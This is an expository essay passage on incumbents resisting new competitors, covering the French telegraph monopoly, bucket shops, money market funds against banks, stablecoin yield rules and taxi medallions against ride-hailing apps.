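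The interior minister, Adrien de Gasparin, mentioned the private line and the fraud when he proposed the law in January 1837, but his main argument was public security. He told the Chamber of Deputies that the revolts of the early 1830s had failed partly because the rebels could not communicate over long distances. Joseph-Marie Portalis, who reported on the bill for the Chamber's committee, also warned that rebels might build telegraphs or misuse the state's. No deputy disputed the point, and both chambers passed the law with few votes against.

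Gasparin had been prefect in Lyon when the city's silk weavers revolted in 1834. They held the city for several days and destroyed its telegraph station, apparently on purpose. The government set up temporary stations outside Lyon, which sent 17 messages while troops retook the city. During an earlier revolt, in 1831, bad weather had cut the line for days, and the only temporary station had sent four messages.

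Lyon therefore showed that the telegraph helped a government put down a revolt, but not that rebels would use one. Hauber notes that the weavers lacked the technical means, and a secret chain of towers, each visible for miles, would have been hard to build and easy to pull down. Officials seem to have sincerely believed in the danger but overestimated it. Hauber traces the fear to royalists who had seen Napoleon retake France within weeks in 1815. When hungry villagers rioted near Lyon in 1817, after a failed harvest, a local judge described a conspiracy that used messengers, church bells and cannon shots as signals. Later investigations found little, and the government transferred the prefect who had believed in the plot.

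The French government was defending its hold on power, like the political losers Acemoglu and Robinson describe. It had little income to protect, since the optical telegraph carried mostly official messages.

### Private messages under supervision

The electric telegraph could carry far more traffic, which made it harder to justify keeping the public out. In 1849 the interior minister, Jules Dufaure, argued that private messages would be no more dangerous than railways if the state kept the sole right to transmit them and could suspend the service. A law of November 1850 adopted this plan, and the service opened to the public in March 1851.

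Senders had to prove their identity and hand in a signed message in ordinary, intelligible language. This language rule denied the public the secrecy that the state's codebooks gave officials. An official copied each message into a register. The telegraph director could refuse a message in the interest of public order or good morals, and the authorities at the destination could delay or withhold it. The government could also suspend private messages on any or all lines.

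A message of up to 20 words, including the address and signature, cost 3 francs plus 12 centimes for every 10 kilometres, or about 7.80 francs from Paris to Lyon. An official who broke the secrecy of a message faced up to five years in prison. For double the price, the receiving office would repeat a message back as a check, but the state accepted no liability for its mistakes.

The ban on private optical lines probably cost the French economy less than one might expect. Field argues that early news of market prices mostly enriched whoever received it first, at the expense of those who received it later. He thinks the larger gains came from using the electric telegraph to run railways and distribution, for which the optical system was a poor substitute. By 1851 French railway companies could get permission to put up their own wires. The state's restrictions did more harm to merchants, newspapers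 and families, who had to wait for the electric service and then let officials read their messages.

Britain shows that a state could protect itself with less control over the telegraph. A private company ran the electric telegraph there and carried the government's messages along with everyone else's. In an emergency, a minister could take over the company's equipment for a week at a time, but had to pay compensation based on its average weekly profit. Mayer thought such a system conflicted with French habits, laws and the needs of government.

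The monopoly did not save the government that created it. A revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe in February 1848, and the rebels there did not need a telegraph. Whoever held the capital also held the network. The writer Chateaubriand had complained of this after the revolution of 1830, when the provinces learned by telegraph that a new king had been chosen in their name. The monopoly outlasted several more regimes, and Hauber traces its effects into the 1990s.

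### Bucket shops

In the United States, private companies owned the telegraph, and the fight was over market prices. Members of the Chicago Board of Trade bought and sold grain, mostly through contracts for later delivery. Outsiders could follow the prices on the ticker, a printing telegraph that Edward Calahan invented in 1867 and that companies leased to banks, hotels and even saloons.

From the late 1870s the ticker supported a new business, the bucket shop, which *Where the Common People Could Speculate* (Hochfelder, 2006) describes. A customer who expected a $50 share to rise could "buy" ten of them, worth $500, for a small commission and a $15 deposit, called a margin, which was 3 percent of the price. The shop bought no shares. It recorded the bet and watched the ticker. If the share rose to $52, the shop owed the customer $20. If it fell to $48.50, the shop kept the $15 unless the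 customer paid in more.

A broker on the New York Stock Exchange would have required a minimum order of 100 shares and a 10 percent margin, or $500 for the same stock. Bets on grain worked like bets on shares, and one large chain accepted them for as little as $10.

Bucket shops left no business records, so their size is uncertain. Anti-gambling reformers counted about 5,000 by 1890. In 1889 the *New York Times* put their daily bets at the equivalent of a million shares, about seven times the average volume on the New York Stock Exchange in June 1888. The price of a seat on the Board of Trade is firmer evidence. By 1888 it had fallen from $2,500 to $800, which Hochfelder attributes to competition from the bucket shops, although a slow market could also have lowered it.

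### Cutting off the prices

The Board depended on the ticker as much as the bucket shops did. Hochfelder points out in *Partners in Crime* that Chicago's prices set the national market for farm produce only because traders everywhere could see them. If the Board stopped sending them out, traders might turn to New York or St. Louis.

In 1882 the Chicago Board of Trade tried to restrict who received its quotations, using contracts that let it refuse applicants. The telegraph companies had little reason to enforce these contracts. Board officials claimed in 1884 that Western Union, the largest company, earned more than $1.2 million a year from renting tickers to bucket shops. The shops also went to court to keep their tickers. In 1883 an Illinois judge, Murray Tuley, ruled for one of them and wrote that the Board was not "engaged in a moral reform movement" but wanted to put down competition.

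On 29 August 1887 the Board's president, Abner Wright, had the instruments of two telegraph companies thrown out of the building. That December he found unfamiliar cables in the basement and ordered them cut with an axe, but they connected the building to the police and fire departments.

State laws helped the Board less than it might have hoped. During the 1880s most states banned trades in which neither side intended to deliver anything, and Illinois passed a law against bucket shops in June 1887. The shops got round such laws by having customers sign slips that promised delivery. They also argued that the Board was breaking the law too, since most of its trades ended without delivery. The Board had more success when it collected evidence for prosecutors. Its investigations from 1896 helped a Chicago grand jury bring 281 indictments and had closed 188 shops by 1899.

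The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1889 that the Board must supply its continuous prices to everyone who wanted them or to nobody. The Board stopped distributing them in 1890. Few bucket shops closed, because they used other exchanges' prices or obtained Chicago's secretly. Many of the Board's own members lost clients to other exchanges, and the Board abandoned the policy in July 1892.

In 1900 the Board cancelled the telegraph companies' contract and began to build its own network, which it planned to extend to about two dozen exchanges. By the spring of 1901 the project was well under way, and Western Union and its rival Postal Telegraph finally gave in. They agreed to send every application for quotations to the Board, and each approved customer had to sign a contract not to pass the prices on to bucket shops.

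### The Christie decision

These contracts did not bind bucket shops that had never signed one and got the prices by other means. The Board asked the courts to stop such shops, but federal appeal courts disagreed about whether they could. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in the Board's favour, by six votes to three, in *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co* (1905).

The bucket shops' main defence was that the Board itself ran the biggest bucket shop. At least three-quarters of the trades in its grain pit ended without a physical delivery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that such trades were still real contracts. Suppose A sells 5,000 bushels to B, B sells the same amount to C, C to D, and D back to A. Delivery would only return the grain to where it started, so the traders cancel their contracts against each other and pay the differences in price. Many traders were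 also protecting a business against price changes, as an exporter does by selling in advance. Holmes added that speculation by "competent men" helped even out prices and prepare for shortages, although incompetent people ruined themselves by imitating them.

Even if the Board did allow illegal trades, Holmes wrote, it still owned its collection of prices, just as someone could own statistics of crime. The collection "stands like a trade secret". The Board had paid to gather it and could keep it private. Sharing it with many people under contract did not make it public, and outsiders could not use prices they had obtained by inducing someone to break such a contract. The Board needed this right only until it had gained its reward, and a lead of a few minutes would probably be enough.

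The bucket shops also called the contracts an illegal monopoly. Holmes replied that the Board could have kept its prices from everyone, so it did not restrain trade by choosing whom to tell.

This reasoning gave the Board a claim against honest rivals that took its prices, as well as against bucket shops. The Court found almost no proof that the defendants ran bucket shops, apart from their refusal to sign the usual contracts, but said the lack of proof did not matter. Holmes left open whether the Board could use its contracts to shut out everyone who did not trade through its members.

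By then the Board's legal campaign had lasted 25 years, involved 248 injunctions and cost about $120,000. The ruling let it pursue the remaining shops, and its investigators supplied evidence to police and prosecutors across the country. In 1909 Congress banned bucket shops in the District of Columbia, which gave federal officials a way to prosecute chains with offices in Washington. By the end of 1915 the shops had almost disappeared.

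### Swindle or cheaper rival

Bucket shops cheated some of their customers. A broker earned a commission whichever way the price moved, but a bucket shop kept what its customers lost. When many customers had bet on the same stock, the owner could sell a little of it cheaply on the real exchange. The low price appeared on the ticker and wiped out the customers' margins before the stock recovered. Margins were so thin that a dip of 3 percent was enough, though a thin margin isn't unfair in itself, because the customer can win more than the deposit. Some shops also posted prices several minutes late or refused bets they expected to lose.

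The later chains, whose offices looked like brokers' offices, also misled people about what they were buying. Ridgway Bowker, a Philadelphia typesetter of about 60, answered a newspaper advertisement in 1903 and opened an account with $150. He lost $3,200, most of his retirement savings, and had to go back to work.

The number of bucket shops that rigged prices is harder to establish. Much of the evidence comes from the exchanges, a journalist campaigning against the shops, and a lightly fictionalised account of the speculator Jesse Livermore, who started out in them. Rigging also needed a broker willing to place the orders, and it became harder after the 1890s, when the exchanges expelled or suspended members who traded for bucket shops.

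The argument that bucket shops were a cheaper rival to the exchanges relies on evidence that the exchanges had little interest in small customers. As late as 1916, only 80 of the New York Stock Exchange's 600 brokers accepted orders for fewer than 100 shares. Some bucket shops served only women, who feared gossip if they went to Wall Street. A newspaper reported in April 1916 that thousands of the shops' customers had opened accounts with Stock Exchange firms when the shops closed, so at least some of them had wanted to trade but had lacked a broker who would take them.

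The exchanges' conduct suggests that they cared more about competition from bucket shops than about the shops' victims. In 1883 a man asked the New York Stock Exchange to investigate bucket shops for possible prosecution. Its officials replied that this was not their job, and that people who lost money in the shops deserved no more help than people who lost at cards. The Board of Trade spent its first two decades of resistance mainly trying to cut off the shops' supply of prices. Banning false orders and late quotations, and requiring each shop to tell customers that it was betting against them, would have dealt with much of the fraud and left small bets available.

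The bank clerks who filled the first bucket shops knew that they were gambling, and the shops gave them a cheap alternative to a broker, though the owner could tilt the odds. The shops defrauded people like Bowker, who thought they were investing. Moving to a real broker protected these investors from rigged bets but not from the risk of borrowing to buy shares, as many small investors found in the crash of 1929.

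### Owning the channel and owning the data

The French state owned its telegraph network, so it could read, refuse or stop any message without claiming to own the information in it. It would have lost this control as soon as people could signal in some other way. The 1837 law therefore had to cover every means of sending signals, and the state needed police and courts to enforce it.

The Board of Trade owned no such channel, and for about 20 years the companies that did could profit from its enemies. Owning the data let the Board act against a bucket shop however the shop had obtained the prices, including through a tapped wire or a bribed telegraph clerk. In a 1906 case before Judge Van Devanter, a year after *Christie*, the traders fighting an injunction no longer denied that the quotations were the Board's property, although three of their lawyers had argued the opposite in the Supreme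 Court.

Data can thus be a chokepoint even when someone else owns the wires, but the Board had an unusual advantage because only its members could use the hall where trading took place. Holmes's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that others might be free to collect the same prices themselves, but in practice a rival had nowhere to do so. The retailers and publishers now trying to keep AI systems out, by contrast, put much of their data on pages that anyone can visit.

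## Money market funds and the banks

Bucket shops served people whose orders were too small for a stockbroker. In the 1970s money market funds similarly served Americans whose savings were too small to earn a market rate of interest, though the funds did so more honestly. Most of these savers had kept their money in a bank or a savings and loan association, a lender that specialised in home mortgages.

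A bank borrows from savers and lends to companies and households. Savers can usually take their money back at any time, while borrowers may need years to repay. The bank earns the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays. In return it judges which borrowers are likely to repay, spreads the savers' money over many loans and absorbs the first losses out of its capital, the money its owners have at stake. Economists use the term disintermediation when savers and borrowers deal with each other without the usual middleman.

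### Regulation Q

Thousands of US banks failed in the early 1930s. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance, banned interest on checking accounts and ordered the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to limit the interest banks could pay on savings. The limit became known as Regulation Q. Its supporters believed that banks had competed too hard for deposits in the 1920s and then made risky investments to cover the cost. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), historians have since pointed to other weaknesses, such as the restrictions on branches that left most banks with too narrow a range of loans.

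The ceiling hardly mattered at first, because in 1936 banks could pay up to 2½ percent on savings, while Treasury bills, short-term loans to the US government, generally paid less than ¼ percent. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5 percent. That year Congress extended the ceilings to savings and loans, but let them pay slightly more than banks so that money would keep flowing into mortgages.

Inflation then pushed market rates far above the ceilings. Banks gave depositors toasters and umbrellas in place of higher interest. Wealthy savers could buy Treasury bills instead, but the smallest cost $10,000. *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters* (Koch, 2014) describes frequent bouts of disintermediation in these years. The ceilings had protected banks from each other, but they also kept banks from raising rates to compete once savers could put their money elsewhere.

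### A share worth one dollar

In 1972, people in New York and California separately had the idea of pooling small savings to buy what only large investors could afford (Financial History, 2024). Their money market funds bought debt due within months, such as Treasury bills, large bank deposits and commercial paper, which is short-term borrowing by companies. The funds passed on the interest, minus expenses. Investors legally owned shares rather than deposits, so Regulation Q did not apply. In *Money Market Funds*, Lybecker (1981), a lawyer who had worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates mutual funds, credited the funds to both cheap computing and clever marketing.

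A fund kept its share price at $1 through accounting that let it value a Treasury bill at what it had paid plus the interest earned so far, ignoring small movements in the market price. From 1974 some funds also let shareholders write checks. The result looked to customers much like a bank account with a better rate.

In mid-1981 a bank could pay 5¼ percent on an ordinary savings account. One-year Treasury bills paid about 15 percent, judging by figures Lybecker gave that July. The table assumes that a money market fund matched the Treasury bill yield after expenses and that prices rose 10 percent over the year, close to the actual rate.

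| $10,000 after one year | Savings account | Money market fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $525 | $1,500 |
| Balance | $10,525 | $11,500 |
| Balance in the first year's prices | $9,568 | $10,455 |

The saver at the bank ended up more than $400 poorer before tax. Someone with $10,000 could also have bought a six-month bank certificate that paid close to the market rate, but would have lost three months' interest by withdrawing early. Money market funds usually had a $1,000 minimum and charged no penalty for withdrawals.

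Money market funds held $3.3 billion in September 1977, according to *The New Money Market*, an article in *Reason* by the newsletter publisher William Donoghue. Federal Reserve chairman Volcker (1981) told Congress that they had doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion in little more than a year. By the end of 1982 they held about $220 billion.

Donoghue argued that the banks had little to complain about. By his figures, only about $20 billion of the funds' assets had come from savings accounts, and the funds had put more than $50 billion into banks. Volcker agreed that banks and savings institutions as a whole did not seem to be short of cash because of the funds. But the funds lent mostly to large banks and companies, so small banks and savings and loans lost deposits that did not come back. Savings and loans could not afford to match the funds' rates because they had made long mortgages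 years earlier at low fixed rates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation* put the savings and loans' expected losses for 1981 at $5 billion.

### The campaign for reserve requirements

The Bowery, a New York savings bank, first turned to the law, asking the Justice Department whether money market funds were illegally taking deposits. In 1979 the department declined to treat the funds as banks, because their investors were shareholders who could lose money, and it called check-writing a "formality".

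The banks then asked for money market funds to be subject to the same reserve requirements as banks. A bank had to keep a fraction of its checking deposits at the Federal Reserve, which paid no interest on them. Lybecker told a meeting of state legislators that this was a cartel's attempt to push down the funds' returns until savers returned to the banks. At 1981 rates, however, an ordinary reserve requirement could not have lowered returns enough to do that. A fund earning 15 percent could still pay 13.2 percent if it had to leave 12 percent of its assets idle. Bringing the return down to 5¼ percent would have taken a 65 percent requirement.

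The bills in state legislatures were more dangerous to the funds. A fund had to treat all its shareholders alike, so it could not hold reserves only for the residents of one state. According to Donoghue, a state that required such reserves would have forced the funds to leave. In Utah, 7,000 of the 20,000 residents who owned fund shares contacted their legislators in 1981, almost all to object, and the bill narrowly failed. Donoghue, the source of these figures, made his living from fund investors, but the outcome fits Comin and Hobijn's point about the advantage of lobbying early. The banks had waited until the funds had millions of customers, and TIME's *Shooting at Money Market Funds* estimated that people had opened 5 million new accounts in three years.

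Volcker supported a narrower rule in Congress. He wanted reserves only for shares that people used like checking accounts, partly out of fairness to banks but mainly to help the Federal Reserve measure and control the money supply. The Fed had imposed a similar rule from March to July 1980, under President Carter's programme against inflation. Funds had to deposit at the Fed, without interest, 15 percent of any growth in their assets. Fund managers responded by setting up duplicate funds.

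The SEC (1981) told Jake Garn, chairman of the Senate banking committee, that reserves would cut investors' returns without making their money much safer. The SEC was largely right, because reserves would have given a fund cash to pay the first investors who left but could not have covered a loss on its investments. Congress, which was then more inclined to remove financial rules than to add them, sided with the SEC and the funds.

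Some of the bankers' requests had more to do with protecting the public. Gunderson (1981), president of the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to make funds state in their advertisements that no government programme insured the money. He wrote that many investors believed it was insured. His members stood to gain if the notice frightened savers, but it was true and would have cost the funds almost nothing. The SEC had considered such a notice in 1980 and left the decision to fund managers. It told Garn that it had received no complaints suggesting that the advertisements misled investors.

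Other requests were more plainly about competition. The Beach Bank of Vero Beach, Florida (1981), urged its congressman to end or severely restrict check-writing by fund shareholders. It also asked Congress to let banks offer a similar account.

### Congress frees the banks

Large banks wanted Congress to repeal the ceilings, while small banks and savings and loans mostly wanted to keep them, with support from builders, estate agents and labour groups. Concern for small savers ended the deadlock. Regulators had allowed higher rates on large deposits, and in 1979 President Carter called the controls "unfair to the small saver". Groups for consumers and retired people also called for repeal.

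The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began to phase out the ceilings on savings interest rates, which were due to end in 1986. It also let households across the country have checking accounts that paid interest. The phase-out was gradual because savings and loans needed time for their old mortgages to be paid off, but market rates soared and savers kept leaving. In 1982 the Garn–St Germain Act let banks and savings and loans offer an insured account at market rates immediately. They opened the first ones that December, and by the end of 1983 the money funds had shrunk to about $180 billion.

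Some states had been considering similar changes. The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 751* (1982) proposed to let local institutions compete for money that was leaving the state. The ban on interest for business checking accounts lasted until 2011, and small banks still worried about its repeal.

The banks recovered by copying the money market funds. They lost the extra profit they had made by paying savers less than the market rate, but they could now pay that rate on insured deposits, which the funds could not match.

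### How a run works

If a bank's loans go bad, its capital absorbs the first losses, and deposit insurance protects ordinary savers if the capital runs out. A money market fund had no capital or insurance, so its shareholders bore any loss, though the fixed share price of $1 hid small ones.

Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and $100 million in assets, and $2 million of its commercial paper becomes worthless. Each share is now worth 98 cents. But until the fund admits the loss, it pays $1 to anyone who leaves, and the remaining shareholders cover the difference.

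| Shares redeemed at $1 | Assets left | Value of each remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $98 million | $0.98 |
| 50 million | $48 million | $0.96 |
| 80 million | $18 million | $0.90 |
| 90 million | $8 million | $0.80 |

A shareholder who suspects even a small loss therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others do, unlike an insured bank depositor. As more people withdraw, the fund runs out of cash and has to sell its investments quickly, often at a poor price, which adds to the loss. Shareholders in other funds may then worry that their own funds hold the same investments, and withdraw too.

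By October 1980, rising interest rates had cut the market value of Institutional Liquid Assets, a fund for large investors, to 99.3 cents a share. SEC orders required such a fund to act if its share value differed from a dollar by more than half a cent. Salomon Brothers, which sold the fund's shares, bought securities from the fund for more than they were worth, bringing the share value back to a dollar. The SEC assured Garn that the fund had never been in danger of insolvency.

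About a dozen funds suffered losses in 1989 and 1990, and about a dozen more in 1994. In every case but one, the firms behind the funds covered the losses, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025). The exception, the Community Bankers U.S. Government Fund, failed in 1994 without causing a wider run. These rescues worked somewhat like capital, except that the firms had set no money aside and could refuse to help. The rescues also gave shareholders little reason to notice what they had given up by leaving a bank.

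Specialists noticed the risk of a run on money market funds. Marcia Stigum described such a run in a 1978 book on the money market. In 1981 Volcker warned that relying too much on money that people could withdraw at once "may be an element of weakness", and he suggested a waiting period of perhaps a few days. A month later the SEC told Garn that it saw no apparent benefit to justify a five-day delay. A product that bypasses an institution can leave out a safeguard for decades before most users find out. The same danger applies to AI systems that replace a professional's checks.

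### The runs of 2008 and 2020

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, founded in 1972 as the first money market fund, held Lehman's commercial paper. On 16 September it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion within a week from prime funds, which bought commercial paper as well as government debt, according to McNamara (2016). Federal Reserve History gives a total of more than $400 billion. Large companies that relied on selling commercial paper to the funds struggled to borrow. In *Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck* (2013), Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues used new data on the funds' losses to show how many besides Reserve Primary had been close to falling below a dollar a share.

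On 19 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee the funds. It said the guarantee applied to any participating fund whose shares fell below $0.995 and covered only what shareholders had held at the close of business that day. The guarantee therefore did not cover money that moved from insured banks into the funds afterwards. The Federal Reserve also lent to banks so that they could buy commercial paper from the funds.

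The government supplied the insurance and emergency credit that the funds had done without for 36 years. When the programme ended in 2009, the U.S. Treasury reported no losses and about $1.2 billion in fees. However, the public would have had to pay if the panic had continued, and the funds had paid no premiums in the years before it.

In 2014 the SEC let prime funds charge a fee for withdrawals, or temporarily suspend them, if the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 percent of its total. The rule was meant to slow runs, but it also gave investors a new reason to withdraw before a fund reached that limit. When the pandemic frightened markets in March 2020, investors ran from prime funds again, and Federal Reserve History concludes that the possibility of fees and suspensions made the run worse. The Fed again lent to banks that bought the funds' assets. In 2023 the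 SEC largely removed the fee and suspension provisions and required funds to hold more assets they could sell quickly.

Much of the money has moved to funds that hold only government securities. These funds are safer because the government is unlikely to default, but they still have no deposit insurance.

### Stablecoins

Volcker predicted in 1981 that if Congress restricted money funds, markets would soon invent another product that would lead to more hearings. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually $1. The issuer earns interest by investing customers' dollars in Treasury bills and bank deposits. A stablecoin can also suffer a run. In March 2023, Circle's stablecoin, USDC, fell below 90 cents after the company disclosed that $3.3 billion of the coin's reserves was stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. USDC recovered when the government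 promised to protect all of the bank's deposits.

This time the banks secured a limit on interest while the stablecoin industry was still fairly small. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, bars an issuer from paying interest to a holder "solely in connection with" holding, using or keeping a stablecoin, according to Dechert's *GENIUS Act*. But the ban does not name the exchanges where most customers keep their coins. An issuer can share its earnings with an exchange, which then pays its customers a "reward". In October 2026 the exchange Coinbase offered up to 3.5 percent on USDC, while the average US savings account paid 0.38 percent, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026).

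Money funds had escaped Regulation Q because a share was not a deposit, and the exchanges were now relying on not being issuers to avoid the ban on paying interest. In February 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed to close this gap. It would presume that an issuer was breaking the ban if the issuer had an arrangement to pay interest to a related company, and that company had an arrangement to pay interest to the coin's holders solely for holding, using or keeping it (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The issuer could try to prove otherwise.

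The banks also argued for their position in the Senate, which was debating a wider cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act. *Bank-approved yield language teeters as Senate weighs CLARITY* (Williams, 2026) reported that senators were considering in July whether to offer the banks' preferred wording on the floor. Republicans revised the bill in September, but it failed in a vote on the 15th, and *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (PYMNTS, 2026) described it as stalled.

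On 21 October the OCC issued its final rule without the presumption. ABC News reported that exchanges could continue passing earnings to customers, case by case. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) described a narrower permission, under which exchanges still cannot pay customers merely for holding coins but may reward other activities, perhaps including lending coins to a pool that other traders draw on. The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027. The OCC did not list what it will allow, so the rule's impact depends on how the agency decides individual cases after that date.

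The American Bankers Association said the rule would preserve the exchanges' position despite Congress's intent "to protect local lending". Small banks had made much the same argument against money funds. Consumer groups, which usually oppose the banks, supported them here, another example of Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. The groups raised the same worry Gunderson had raised in 1981, that customers might mistake a reward account for an insured one.

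The Clarity Act was still stalled in late October. Its latest text would let regulators stop previously permitted rewards if withdrawals substantially harmed the deposits of community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets). Regulators could do this even if the coins had become no less safe for their holders.

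## Taxi licences, ride-hailing apps and robotaxis

Banks could copy the money market funds, but New York taxi owners had fewer alternatives. For most owners, their most valuable asset was a city licence, which was valuable because the city issued so few.

### The price of a medallion

In 1937, New York created the taxi medallion, a metal plate that served as a licence, to deal with a flood of unlicensed cabs. The city sold about 12,000 medallions at $10 each, according to Donnelly's *The taxi medallion bubble*. By the 2010s there were still fewer than 14,000, and only cars with a medallion could pick up street hails in the busiest parts of Manhattan.

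The city grew richer while the number of taxis barely changed, so a medallion earned its owner a rent. Many owners didn't drive and collected this rent by leasing the medallion to drivers who had none. The price of a medallion was what buyers would pay for all the future rent. If the rent is R a year, buyers expect it to grow at a rate g, and they want a return of r on their money, the price is

R / (r − g).

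The table uses invented rents and a required return of 8 percent.

| Yearly rent | Expected growth | Price of a medallion |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | None | $500,000 |
| $40,000 | 4 percent a year | $1,000,000 |
| $15,000 | None | $187,500 |

The price of a taxi licence can double because buyers expect its rent to grow, even if the rent hasn't risen yet, and a competitor can halve the price just by making buyers stop expecting that growth.

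New York taxi medallions cost about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million around 2014. Rosenthal, a *New York Times* reporter, traced much of drivers' later financial ruin to industry leaders who had pushed prices up for more than a decade and steered drivers into loans. One driver who earned about $30,000 a year signed a contract to pay $1.7 million. The city made money selling medallions and failed to regulate the lenders, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2025). After reports of a 17 percent price drop in November 2014, a spokesperson for the city's taxi commission called them "speculative" and "misleading", according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014).

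Uber and Lyft were by then taking passengers. The Brooklyn Eagle reports that monthly taxi rides fell from 13 million in January 2013 to 9.6 million in January 2016, while the price of a medallion fell from just over $1 million to around $600,000. A medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017, according to CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?*. In October 2025, medallion prices ranged from $90,000 to $200,000, according to Washington Square News' *Trouble for taxis in a struggling industry* (2025).

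People who bought licences near the peak price had paid in advance for decades of economic rent, so they earned little more than a normal return even before Uber arrived. In 1975, the economist Gordon Tullock called this pattern the transitional gains trap. Early owners had sold and kept the gains, while late buyers, many of them immigrant drivers in debt, had the most to lose from any change. In 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans of $170,000, with payments of about $1,122 a month.

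The city also inspected taxis, fixed their fares and checked their drivers, all of which it could have done without limiting the number of taxis. The limit did help against traffic jams, and this became a serious argument for having one once ride-hailing cars crowded Manhattan.

### Launching first

Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. When regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service, it dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. It said it was a technology company that connected riders with drivers rather than a taxi service. A similar distinction had kept money market funds outside the banking rules. By 2013 Uber and Lyft were letting people carry passengers in their own cars.

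Uber often entered a city before anyone had settled whether the service was legal. It kept fares low to attract riders quickly, and asked them to complain if officials tried to stop it. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth in 2015, and that July the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars. The mayor shelved the plan within days. Shareholders had saved the money funds in Utah in a similar way, but Uber mobilised its customers deliberately and in many cities. Because it had customers before most legislators had considered the subject, the taxi industry lost the head start in lobbying that Comin and Hobijn attribute to old producers.

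Uber also used a program called Greyball to deceive officials. In Portland, Oregon, in 2014, it showed enforcement officers a false version of the app so that they could not order a car and catch the driver.

The strategy worked in most of the United States. California created a new licence for ride-hailing companies in 2013, and most states passed similar laws over the next four years. Many of those laws stopped cities from making stricter rules.

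### London, the EU Court of Justice and New York

London had no limit on the number of taxis. Black-cab drivers had to learn some 25,000 streets for an exam called the Knowledge, and in return only they could pick up passengers who hailed them in the street. Uber operated under the separate licence for minicabs, which customers had to book. The city's transport authority could refuse to renew that licence whenever it expired.

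Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, citing how the company reported serious crimes, its background and medical checks on drivers, and Greyball, software that could block regulators from fully accessing the app. More than 850,000 people signed a petition in Uber's support. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence after it changed its practices. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, because unauthorised drivers had put their own photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity checks and won an 18-month licence in 2020, then a 30-month one in 2022.

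The court had to decide whether Uber was a "fit and proper" operator at the time of the hearing, so Uber could win by correcting its faults before then. The licence refusals improved safety checks but did not stop Uber from operating, and did little for black-cab drivers' income.

A Barcelona taxi drivers' association sued Uber over UberPop, a service that used unlicensed private drivers. The Spanish judge asked the EU Court of Justice whether Uber was an online service, which EU law would protect from many national restrictions, or a transport service, which each country could regulate. The Court ruled in December 2017 that it was a transport service, because Uber set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers, and because the drivers would not have found these passengers without the app.

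The ruling left European governments free to require licences, but its practical effect was limited because Uber had already withdrawn UberPop from Spain and used licensed drivers in most of the EU. In 2023 the Court held that Barcelona's limit of one hire car with a driver for every 30 taxis broke EU law. A city may restrict such cars to manage traffic or protect the environment, but not to keep the taxi trade profitable.

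New York returned to the idea of a limit in August 2018, when the council stopped new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. Officials later extended the freeze. By then the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. The drivers' distress was now a stronger argument than Uber's argument about waiting times. The freeze slowed the growth in traffic but did not restore the value of taxi medallions. It also made existing licences scarce, so new drivers often had to rent a car from someone who already held a licence.

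### Protections lost and rebuilt

Many cities checked taxi drivers' fingerprints against police records. Uber and Lyft paid private firms to search records by name instead. Massachusetts ran its own checks on about 71,000 ride-hailing drivers in 2017 and rejected some 8,200 who had passed the companies' checks, partly because the state looked further back. When Austin's voters kept a fingerprint rule in 2016, both companies left the city. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode the rule.

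Insurance had a similar gap, because ordinary car policies don't cover paid driving and the ride-hailing companies' own policies at first protected people mainly during a ride. On the last night of 2013, an Uber driver waiting for a request hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco, and Uber denied responsibility because the driver had no passenger. From 2015 California required insurance while drivers waited for requests, and $1 million of cover once they accepted one. In 2025 the state cut the required cover for injuries caused by uninsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person.

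Drivers' pay took longer to recover. Ride-hailing companies treated drivers as self-employed, so minimum wage laws did not apply. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. New York had set its own minimum in 2019, using a rate for each mile and minute with a passenger. It divided these rates by 0.58, because drivers had passengers for only 58 percent of their working time. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum was

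(7.5 × $0.631 + 30 × $0.287) / 0.58 = $23.

The rule allowed a company to eventually pay less per trip if its drivers spent less time idle. This discouraged companies from putting too many cars on the road, but they responded by locking some drivers out of the app at quiet times.

Massachusetts requires ride-hailing companies to pay drivers at least $32.50 an hour, but only for the time they spend collecting and carrying passengers. Curtis (2026) attacked the rule in *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare*. Adame (2026) reports in *‘This affects our income’* that the state's drivers voted to form a union in May 2026.

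### Drunk driving and assaults

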